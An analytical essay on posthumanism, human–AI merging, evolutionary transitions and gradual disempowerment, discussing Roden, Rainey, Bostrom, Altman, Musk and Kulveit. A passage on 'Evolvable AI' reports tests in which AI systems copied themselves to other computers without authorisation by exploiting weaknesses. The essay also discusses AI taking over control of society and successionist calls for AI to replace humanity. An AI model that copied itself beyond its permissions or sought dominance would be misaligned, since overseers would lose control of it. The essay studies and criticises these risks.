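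Roden cites the bioethicist Allen Buchanan, who points out that enhancing a capacity makes it work more effectively but may not improve the welfare of whoever has it. Roden defines posthumans by their separation from humans, which leaves open whether it would be good for them to exist, even if people who use the word "posthuman" are not neutral about that.

A biological definition would be neutral too. Nicholas Agar, another bioethicist, suggested that posthumans would arise when enhancement left some people unable to breed with the rest. Roden thinks this definition relies too heavily on how species formed in the past. Engineers can already move genes between species, and an AI does not reproduce sexually.

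### The posthuman impasse

Roden's neutrality leads to what he calls the posthuman impasse. If our technology might produce posthumans, we ought to evaluate that prospect, because the results could be wonderful or dreadful. But posthumans might be so unlike us that we could not judge their lives. We could instead consider only what technology does for humans, but Roden thinks that would be irresponsible.

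Roden illustrates the difficulty with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents without any inner life run an economy too fast for people to follow and pulverise inhabited planets to put them to "productive" use. Stross can stipulate that this is bad, because he invented it. Roden thinks real posthumans would be harder to assess, and says we can't assume that a world with only posthumans would be worse than one with only humans.

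Roden's solution starts from the claim that a disconnection would be emergent, meaning nobody could work out its important features in advance. He compares it to the work of nineteenth-century logicians such as Frege and Boole, which later became a basis for programming languages. No forecaster of the time could have predicted the effects of that work. People could find out what posthumans are like only once some existed. Roden concludes that if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we also have an interest in making or becoming them where that would help us understand them.

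This conclusion doesn't follow. Roden wants to evaluate posthumans to help people reach good outcomes and avoid bad ones, and a verdict reached after posthumans exist is too late for that. Doctors have a strong interest in knowing whether a new drug is fatal, but that doesn't justify giving it to every patient. They run a small trial and stop it if it goes badly. It is hard to see how anyone could run such a trial with posthumans. A creation that a laboratory can still switch off has not left the Wide Human, and once it has left, the laboratory may be unable to stop it.

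Roden might reply that disconnection could happen gradually, and that beings able to think in both human and posthuman ways could act as interpreters. These interpreters would help people evaluate the first posthumans. But he also says that posthumans might have very little in common with one another, so understanding one kind might not help people evaluate the next.

Roden answers an objection from the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do something that could be very harmful. He says a strict version would forbid almost any technology, and even giving a technology up, since that has uncertain effects too. A moderate version requires reasonable evidence of harm, and he replies that with disconnection there won't be any until the technology is nearly ready. He is right about the strict version, but his reply to the moderate one only supports developing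 a technology until people can see the danger, at which point they could decide to stop.

His later work also weakens the case for going further. In 2018 Roden discussed "hyperplastic" agents, which could change their own structure in arbitrarily fine ways. Such an agent might have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, because it could never predict from a physical change to itself what it would then believe or want. Roden allows that these agents may be impossible. But if someone made one, people might not recognise it as an agent, and its existence would do little to resolve the impasse.

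Roden also came to doubt that his thesis gives any criteria for recognizing a disconnection when it happens, and he described a political version of this problem. A society can't deliberate about becoming posthuman without settling who has a say, but becoming posthuman would change who has one. If half a country wanted to become posthuman, its citizens would have to decide whether to count the preferences those people have now or the ones they would have afterwards.

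### How separate organisms become one

Rainey's threshold comes from the study of major evolutionary transitions, in which things that once reproduced independently became parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells formed multicellular organisms, and solitary insects formed colonies.

The most instructive case for AI is the complex cell, the kind that makes up animals and plants. It began as an association between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. The two now reproduce as parts of one cell.

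Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into a single evolutionary individual. They imagine an AI spread through a society's institutions that learns from people and influences them but does not reproduce. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible division of labour in which humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle the information.

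Rainey calls a human and an AI taken together a "composite". Natural selection can act on composites only if they meet three conditions:

- **Variation.** Composites differ from one another in ways that affect their success.
- **Reproduction.** Composites give rise to new composites.
- **Heredity.** New composites resemble the ones they came from.

These conditions raise a puzzle about how any transition could start. If selection can act on wholes only after they reproduce as wholes, it can't be what first gives them that ability. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, answers that outside circumstances can supply the missing properties first, a process biologists call ecological scaffolding.

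He reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell with two strains of bacteria, one that glows red and one that glows green. An equal mixture looks yellow. The researchers put mixtures into 60 small wells and, every 48 hours, picked the 30 communities closest to yellow. They started two new communities from each of these, using a sample of about 100 cells for each new community, and discarded the other 30. After 35 rounds, the communities were still yellow. When the researchers picked 30 at random instead, the green strain, which grows faster, took over completely.

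The two strains had no existing partnership, but they shared a fate because the researchers' rule made each community survive or die as a whole. Rainey expects partners under such a rule to eventually evolve ways of staying together without it. His support for this comes from mathematical models, not from the experiment with red and green bacteria. For humans and AI, a law or custom could play the role of the researchers' rule.

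### Three routes to a human–AI individual

The complex cell formed from microbes of separate lineages, whereas AI comes from within human society. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage makes a new component and then absorbs it into its own reproduction. Rainey distinguishes three routes by which humans and AI might become one individual.

On the first route, AI persists as infrastructure and does not reproduce. Its developers retrain and update it, and it keeps the improvements, much as Lamarck thought organisms pass on traits acquired during life. Rainey says present large language models broadly fit this description. Such systems could affect which people have children. If institutions allowed people to have children only in combination with a particular AI system, selection would come close to acting on the pair, but the pair itself still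 would not reproduce. Rainey is more cautious than in his paper with Hochberg, which put an AI of this kind at the centre of the new individual. He now thinks these systems remain largely outside full individuality in Darwin's sense.

On the second route, AI systems reproduce, vary and evolve as their own lineages, and then form partnerships with humans. This route most resembles the meeting of the two microbes. The partners could have conflicting interests, so they would need a way to punish cheats or choose better partners.

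This is also the route by which AI seems most likely to cross Roden's threshold. An AI lineage that maintained itself without people would be posthuman in his sense. It would lose that independence if it later formed a partnership with humans in which neither could reproduce alone. Its descendants would still be posthuman, however, because Roden's definition includes every wide descendant of something that has disconnected.

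On the third route, children inherit AI from their parents. The law might require every child to receive an assistant copied from the parents' own, including everything it had learned about them. Nobody would have to alter human genes or implant anything. Families whose assistants helped them raise more children would become more common, and so would their assistants. Rainey thinks this is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. An AI that families inherited would be tied ever more closely to human reproduction, and so would be far from disconnection.

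Rainey accepts that the same reasoning could apply to hammers, which families have always handed down. But he says that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, so the two could come to depend on each other much faster. This is a difference of speed and degree, which may be enough for his purpose.

### Which conditions present systems meet

Human–AI pairs already vary, because people use different systems in different ways and many systems adapt to their users. Rainey says that devices affect people's health and choice of partner, so some of this variation probably affects how many children they have. But the pairs do not yet reproduce as units, because children inherit their parents' pairings only partially at best. Parents sometimes give children a phone with the parents' applications and accounts on it, but no rule makes this copying reliable.

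Software updates are a further obstacle to heredity. Rainey notes that people and their gut microbes would evolve together as units if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and never acquired others. An AI supplier can replace the model behind an assistant for millions of users at once, which is like giving them all the same new microbes.

The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, shows how much this matters:

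R = h²S

Here S is how far the parents exceed the average in some trait, h² is the fraction of this difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose the composites that reproduce score 10 points above average on a test of how well the human and the AI work together. If their offspring inherit half of this advantage, the average rises by 5 points. If updates erase the advantage before the offspring grow up, h² is close to zero, and the average hardly changes however strong the selection is.

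Businesses might get round both the updates and the slowness of human generations. Rainey notes that firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit staff there. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the composites that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey thinks such firms would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. Franchises already do something similar with manuals and training courses, but AI might let a firm copy much more of its decision-making.

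*Cognition spaces* raises a similar possibility, based on how culture spreads. Ideas, songs and habits once spread only through human minds and institutions. AI systems can now copy them easily, including those that don't serve human interests, and over long periods this might make human–AI pairs a new unit of selection.

None of this makes a whole society an evolutionary individual. The 2025 paper *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human societies may undergo major transitions but not transitions in individuality. Rainey took the same view of societies without AI in a 2023 paper. One society may replace another, as grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but it doesn't produce offspring societies the way a honeybee colony produces new colonies.

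Bownds (2025) discusses Rainey and Hochberg's paper *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* in a blog post of the same title. Bownds takes the paper to mean that rival cultures, each with its own AI, might compete ever faster. Such competition would still not amount to reproduction. And if the whole world formed one jointly steered civilisation, it would have no others to compete with.

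### When a product of a lineage turns against it

Something that a lineage produces can also come to harm it. The best biological example is transmissible cancer. Most cancers die with the animal they grow in, but a few have spread from one animal to another, including a venereal tumour in dogs, a facial tumour in Tasmanian devils, and cancers in several species of shellfish. Each began when body cells escaped the controls that normally limit their growth. Their descendants now live in other animals' bodies, where they mutate and evolve by natural selection. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* uses these cancers to show that an organism's own tissue can become a separate lineage that harms its hosts.

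In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a simple group sometimes helped to start new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new bodies. A lineage's product can become a tumour or a useful part, depending on the conditions in which it evolves.

An AI that copied itself from computer to computer would resemble a transmissible cancer, in that it would have its own line of descent but still rely on machines that people build and power. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control how AI reproduces and what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry regards the breeder scenarios as domestication, because people set the tests and control reproduction at every stage. He thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close AI is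 to uncontrolled evolution, but agrees that such evolution would be a serious threat.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites tests in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and in which they exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. These results show that present AI can reproduce, at least under test conditions. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this falls short of evolution, which also requires copies to differ from one another and pass on their differences. They add that even careful breeders can go wrong, because breeders can test only how a system behaves and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

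Boudry is right that people still do most of the breeding, since companies decide which models to train and release. But their control is incomplete. An article on the website Human Progress describes house cats as only partly domesticated because people don't fully control their reproduction. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are similar, except that people still do the copying. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for when an AI deployment has become too able to evolve, and should examine the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

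Boudry and Roden use the word "feral" differently. Boudry would call an AI feral if it reproduced outside human control, while Roden would also require it to function outside the human network. A self-copying AI that ran on stolen computing time could meet Boudry's standard but not Roden's. It might do great harm without being posthuman in Roden's sense.

### Who would govern a composite?

A composite that reproduced as a unit would not necessarily think as one. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones. Shi says humans and AI would form a cognitive individual only if they maintained a shared understanding of events over time, used it in different kinds of thinking, and could revise it together. Some human-AI pairs have begun to develop stable joint routines, but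 nobody has shown this stronger kind of integration. So a family might inherit the same AI for a hundred generations, and someone reading a log of the decisions made could still clearly tell the human's from the AI's.

Reproducing together would not make the partners equal either. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that a transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms. But when mitochondria became part of the cell, the more stable form was the whole cell, which offers little reassurance to whichever partner might end up in the mitochondrion's position.

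In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey raises the possibility that humans could end up in an essential but subordinate role. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the lineage that starts a transition will control the result. Mitochondria are essential to the cell, for example, but the nucleus regulates it. If AI regulated the composite of humans and AI in the same way, the two would have become one evolutionary individual, but people would have lost their share in steering it.

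## The view that people should merge with AI

Rainey's composites could form without anyone planning them, but some writers and company founders want people to merge with AI deliberately. Some think enhanced people could live better lives, and Bostrom is the best-known defender of this view. Others think merging is the safest course, because AI can't leave behind people who have become part of it. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman have both made this argument, although what they said in 2026 fits it less well.

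### Bostrom's argument from benefit

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, lists three central capacities that would make someone posthuman if new technology raised them far beyond the present human maximum:

- **Healthspan** is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive.
- **Cognition** covers memory, reasoning and attention, and also the ability to appreciate things like music, humour and mathematics.
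- **Emotion** is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

One of these is enough. Someone who was still vigorous at 170 would be posthuman even with an ordinary memory.

Bostrom defends two fairly modest claims. The first is that some posthuman lives would be very good, though he accepts that others would be wretched. The second is that most people now alive could benefit from some way of becoming posthuman.

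Bostrom argues mostly from what people already want. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when the same respondents were asked to imagine reaching 100 through a careful diet, exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64% said it would be worth it. Bostrom suspects that the second question felt more like a real choice. He also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% of whom would not accept any shortening of their lives in exchange for excellent health. He thinks the very old are better judges of whether another year is worth having than the young people who say they wouldn't want it.

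Bostrom's argument about cognition has the same form. A millionaire gets much less from an extra $100 than a pauper does, but gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. If each gain within the human range is worth having, he sees no reason why gains should lose their value exactly where that range ends. He finds emotion harder to assess, and suggests we may be like children who can't see why adults make a fuss about romantic love. In *Transhumanist Values*, he adds that the thoughts and experiences open to humans are presumably a tiny part of what is possible.

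Bostrom says that new information could defeat this argument. Its weakest step is the one beyond the human range, because nobody can yet report on having a posthuman mind in the way that very old patients can report on being very old. The large number of unexplored ways of being adds little support, since they presumably include terrible lives as well as wonderful ones. The case for longer health is strong, though, because people already know its benefit.

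The argument also has little to do with AI, since a drug that stopped ageing would make people posthuman in Bostrom's sense. He sets aside feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society, so he doesn't claim to show that a country should pursue enhancement.

### Altman's and Musk's argument from safety

Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), argued that merging with machines was "probably our best-case scenario". He thought that superhuman AI was coming unless humanity destroyed itself first. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another. The alternative he described was for humanity to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main software.

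Altman used "merge" loosely enough to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. He believed the merge had begun a few years earlier with phones, search engines and social media.

Musk's version of this view is about speed, because he thought that communicating through fingers was too slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes a 2018 statement in which he said that Neuralink's long-term purpose was a high-bandwidth connection to the brain, so that people could be "symbiotic with AI".

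Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. AI more intelligent than people will arrive whatever anyone does.
2. If it stays separate from people, the two will come into conflict.
3. If people merge with it, they will be on the same side.
4. A fast enough connection will keep the human part of the merged being relevant.

Altman's recent statements give reason to doubt step 1. In July 2026 he said that humanity was now in the singularity, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026). But on 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits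 could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, which leaves room for human enhancement. Gizmodo also reported that Altman would co-found a brain-implant company whose name apparently comes from his 2017 essay. But he no longer describes merging as the only good outcome.

Musk has moved in another direction. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that machines should succeed humanity. The post doesn't say what should happen to people afterwards, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still has concerns about AI safety. But a bootloader has no further role once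 a computer's main software is running. Altman used the same image in 2017 to describe the outcome that a successful merge would avoid.

### Would merging prevent a conflict?

In 2017 Altman wrote that the joint evolution of people and AI "probably cannot be stopped". The November proposal makes sense only if laboratories can stop, or at least wait. If they can, people don't need to merge to survive. But the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* casts doubt on strict limits in general because they would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It concludes that people may need to fuse with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world. Step 1 is therefore still open, and merging remains a fallback for anyone who expects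 limits to fail.

The conflict in step 2 depends on AI's aims, because two species fight over dominance only if both seek it. If an AI did seek dominance, connecting it to people's brains would give it a new way to pursue that aim. A merger is safe only with an AI that already cares about its human partners, and laboratories that knew how to build such an AI would have much less need for a merger.

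Being on one team would not end conflict either. All humans belong to one species, yet they have fought one another throughout history. If one country's leaders merged with one company's AI and their rivals merged with another company's, the world would have two teams, each more capable than before.

Altman's own examples of merging include phones that "control us and tell us what to do when" and algorithms that he found very hard to resist. If this is how a merge begins, people can merge with machines and lose control to them at the same time. The argument from safety needs step 4 to rule this out.

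### Ten bits per second

Musk's proposal assumes that the connection is what slows people down. Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that the limit is in the brain. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

Typing shows how they reach this figure. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. English words average about five characters, and because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit:

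2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers might be responsible, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information before they have to act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying the right one takes 65 bits. A champion studied it for 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits per second. Other tasks give broadly similar results:

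| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Tetris, expert play | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional play | 10 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The range is wide, so "10 bits" is best taken as an order of magnitude. But the difference between 5 and 50 is small compared with the billion or so bits per second that the eyes and other senses take in. Zheng and Meister think that people overestimate their own speed because they could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and this feels like being able to do them all at once. They call this "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes he used, and suggest that he could just use a telephone instead.

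An AI system that wrote 100 words a second, in English as predictable as a person's, would produce 500 bits per second, or 50 times as much as the typist. A thousand copies running in parallel would produce 500,000 bits per second, and the typist's contribution would be one part in 50,000. If an implant somehow made her ten times faster, her contribution would rise to one part in 5,000, but the owners of the AI could cancel this gain by running ten times as many copies. Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at "kilobits" per second, which is at least a hundred times the typist's rate.

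The human part could still matter despite this comparison, because bits don't measure importance. An energy minister who chooses one of three plans conveys at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. A faster connection would save her a fraction of a second but wouldn't improve her choice.

The human speed limit matters most when she has to check the AI's work. At 45 bits per second, the fastest reading rate in the table, she could read 9% of what a single copy writes and almost none of what a thousand copies write. Altman and Brockman want the first limit on AI to depend on whether people can still monitor what it does. If the human speed limit is in the brain, as Zheng and Meister believe, more electrodes won't remove it.

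### Objections to the estimate

The most common objection is that Zheng and Meister leave out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, each with only ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. Angle writes for Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but his arithmetic is right.

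Neither point rescues Musk's argument, because people steer a society through conscious tasks such as reading, arguing and voting, not through balance and posture. Sauerbrei himself finds the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Angle also objects that experience is richer than decision. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but an interface that conveyed only that bit would remove everything that makes the game fun. His objection is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost movement or sight. It supports Bostrom's argument from benefit more than the argument from safety.

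Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a harder problem for the estimate. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang says only experiments can settle how large such a stream is, but he doubts, on evolutionary grounds, that it runs thousands of times faster than behaviour. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution while their main rhythms have hardly changed, perhaps because the brain has to keep time with muscles.

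Jiang also distinguishes what an implant can record from what a person means to express. A brain may prepare a word and then reject it, or begin an action and cancel it. If the implant waits for the user to confirm each decoded thought, the system can work only as fast as the user confirms them. Predicting what the user wants can save some of these confirmations, as autocomplete does. But a system that routinely acted on unconfirmed thoughts would be making the final choice itself. A minister with such an implant might appear to decide a hundred times faster, but the software would be making many of the decisions.

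The only way left to save step 4 is to make the brain itself faster or able to follow many trains of thought at once. That would be cognitive enhancement of Bostrom's kind, and it would require far more than a better connection between brain and computer. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

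### What brain-computer interfaces can do in 2026

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain and turns them into commands. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor by thought, according to Vance's *LIFE* magazine article *The Merge*. In the company's VOICE trial for people who have lost the ability to speak, one participant called up the AI agent Grok by thought and gave it a task. He also phoned his wife with a synthetic voice and typed without a keyboard, Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*.

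These are large gains for people who can't speak or use their hands, but they are not yet gains over ordinary speech. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and a 2023 implant that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. Counted the same way, the second rate is about 5 bits per second, half that of a fast typist. Jiang reports that recent systems decode attempted speech at high rates, but the user still has to try to speak.

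Devices that don't require surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports that people pointing at targets on a screen achieved about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the brain interface.

The Grok demonstration is the closest of these to what Musk has in mind, but it is also the least like a merger. The participant gave an instruction and the agent carried it out, as it would have for someone with a keyboard. The implant restored his ability to use AI as other people do, but it didn't make him part of the AI, and nothing in the demonstration suggests that he could follow the agent's work any faster than they can.

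### Would the merged being be you?

Merging with AI would carry a risk even if engineers solved the problem of speed. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who replaced more and more of their brain with AI might not survive the process, which would defeat the purpose if they had merged in order to survive. The resulting being could have their memories and sincerely believe that it was them, and still be someone else. Whether it was the same person depends on what makes a person the same over time, which philosophers have not settled. If a person is a particular living brain, replacing the brain ends the person, and if a person is a pattern of memories and traits, a large enough change to the pattern may do the same.

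Bostrom's 2008 essay contains a reply. He accepts that a man called Joe Bloggs could not simply become the composer Joseph Haydn, since Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills on the way. But a person could become posthuman and keep these things. Bostrom thinks that identity is most likely to survive under certain conditions:

- The changes add to or improve existing capacities without sacrificing any.
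- They happen gradually over a long time.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The person can still use the old capacities from time to time.
- Memories and many basic desires remain.
- Many relationships remain as well.
- The change fits the story the person tells about their own life.

He adds that growing up is at least as drastic. An adult knows far more than the infant she once was and remembers almost nothing of being one, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune. He argues that a standard of identity strict enough to rule out becoming posthuman would also rule out growing up. He makes a similar reply to Walter Glannon, a bioethicist who thinks a person's memories and plans could not stay connected for more than about 200 years.

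The comparison with childhood is persuasive for a longer life or a better memory, but less so for merging with AI. A child's new abilities develop within the child, while a merged person's would come from a system that could already think without her. If that system eventually did nearly all the thinking, she might keep every memory but have little control over what the merged mind did.

Gradual change is also not enough by itself. Bloggs could turn into Haydn over fifty years, and Bostrom says it is not at all clear that he would still be Bloggs. The conditions about memory, desire and choice matter more. Altman's merge is gradual, but he describes it as already happening and probably beyond people's power to stop. People who felt they had to merge to avoid being left behind would hardly be choosing each step freely. Bostrom's reply therefore applies much better to someone who wants to be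 enhanced than to someone who merges out of fear.

### Where merging becomes replacement

If the human part of a merged being shrinks far enough, merging becomes hard to distinguish from replacing humans with AI, which successionists favour. The journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted by Torres, describes successionists as believing that AI could become morally better than us. On this view, it would therefore be wrong to hold AI back or even to align it with human values, and humanity should hand over the world to AI even if humans then go extinct.

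The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this view in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to take over from it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), said in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for the succession and not resist it. The writer Daniel Faggella argues for a "worthy successor", an AI valuable enough that people should be glad to let it determine the future. Musk's October post sounds similar, but one sentence about bootloaders is weak evidence that he shares their view.

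Torres thinks the term "successionism" leaves out people who deserve similar criticism. Many in Silicon Valley reject the idea that separate AIs should succeed humans, but want to become posthuman themselves through radical enhancement or uploading (copying a mind into software). Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and Torres reports that Altman signed up with a company that hopes to do this after his death. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he also says this carries risks.

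Torres separates two steps in this outlook. People first create or become a posthuman species, which then replaces humanity. Torres calls accepting only the first step the coexistence view, and considers it implausible. Once posthumans ran everything, ordinary humans would have no economic, scientific or political use but would still consume resources that posthumans could put to purposes they thought better. Torres concludes that biological humans would soon die out, whatever the people who began the process had intended.

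A transhumanist can reply that nobody has to take part. In *In defense of posthuman dignity*, Bostrom (2005) writes that transhumanists want enhancement to be widely available and individuals to have broad discretion over which technologies they use. On this view, people can stay as they are if they prefer, and if humanity gradually became posthuman through many individual choices, nobody would have been replaced. In his later essay, Bostrom also assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status. Posthumans who accepted this would have no right to get rid of humans.

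The reply answers the charge that transhumanists must want ordinary humans to disappear. It is a weaker answer to Torres's prediction, because a right to remain human does little for people who can't afford land, food or energy. But Torres is also too quick to infer that humans who were no longer useful would disappear. Many societies support people who are too old or ill to work, because other people care about them. On the other hand, humans have driven many animals extinct without hating them, by taking the land they lived on. The fate of ordinary humans would depend on what posthumans valued and on whether humans kept enough power to protect themselves. A policy of individual choice doesn't guarantee that posthumans would care about humans or that humans would keep that power.

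## The view that humans must stay in charge

Some critics think people shouldn't share control of a society with AI at all. Others could accept an equal partnership but doubt it would last. They expect humans' share of control to shrink until people no longer steer society, which would make posthumanity a passing stage. The most developed account of how this could happen describes gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society as AI replaces human participation.

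### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies, states and cultures have served human interests as well as they have. Part of the answer is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems have also always needed people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to carry them. So whoever ran a country or company had a reason to keep people alive and fairly cooperative, even if they didn't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

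AI could remove the need for human workers. Machines have replaced workers before, but those workers could usually move to jobs that machines couldn't do. If AI can do those jobs too, workers may have no other jobs to move to. A firm that kept its human staff would cost more to run and lose business to one that didn't. People who lost their wages would also lose much of their influence as customers, so firms would have less reason to make what they wanted.

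A state funded by taxes on AI companies doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or another resource and can more easily ignore its people. If AI also staffed the ministries, the police and the army, citizens could no longer put pressure on the government by striking or refusing to fight. They might still vote, but the government could ignore the result at much less risk.

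Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that led all its followers to starve would die out with them, so the cultures that lasted had to be compatible with human survival. AI systems that write, compose and keep people company could spread ideas that are incompatible with it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical response, counts this among the paper's best points.

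Today each system can correct the others. When employers treat people badly, for example, voters can demand labour laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect these checks to weaken together, because AI companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and persuasion to win laws that help them grow further. Using one system to repair another may only move the problem. If a state replaced lost wages with a basic income, people would depend for their livelihoods on a government that no longer needed them.

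The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence falls, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get even food. Neither outcome requires an AI that seeks power or disobeys orders, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either.

### What would keep the human share from shrinking?

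When a minister and AI jointly steer an energy ministry, the arrangement is fairly secure only while the ministry needs the minister. Once regions accept deals that AI has negotiated, her involvement starts to look like a drawback.

The cost could be large, because human approval takes time. *the many paths to permanent disempowerment*, which came out of a 2025 research training programme, puts the problem in four words: "Human veto is uncompetitive". A made-up example shows how a modest disadvantage adds up. Suppose that firms making up 90% of an economy wait for a person to approve their main decisions, and grow by 3% a year. The other 10% let AI decide and grow by 10% a year. After *t* years, the share of the economy under human approval is

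0.9 × 1.03ᵗ / (0.9 × 1.03ᵗ + 0.1 × 1.10ᵗ)

This share falls to about half after 33 years and to 8% after 70. No firm in the example ever changes its policy, so nobody decides to hand anything over. The firms under human approval also do well by ordinary standards, growing to nearly eight times their original size in 70 years, so the people who run them could easily miss the decline in their share.

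The example assumes that the difference in growth lasts for decades and that nobody intervenes. A national law requiring human approval everywhere would remove the difference within that country, but not between countries. Customers might also pay extra to deal with firms run by people. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such measures, including compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but regard limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps. The limits would not remove the incentive to replace people, and anyone who got around them would gain an advantage.

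*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while AI still needed people for important work, the human share might settle at whatever level that work supported. Progress showed little sign of stopping in 2026. Anthropic said its AI model Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Laboratories or governments could still choose to stop, and OpenAI's proposed limits on AI would require something like this. But joint steering would then depend on people continuing to hold AI back.

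### Can owners and voters direct obedient AI?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that someone will still own the computers and factories. Unless the law lets AI hold property, the owners will be human, and AI could invest on their behalf as venture capitalists do now. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since they are easily copied, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would also remain the main customers for films, news and other culture.

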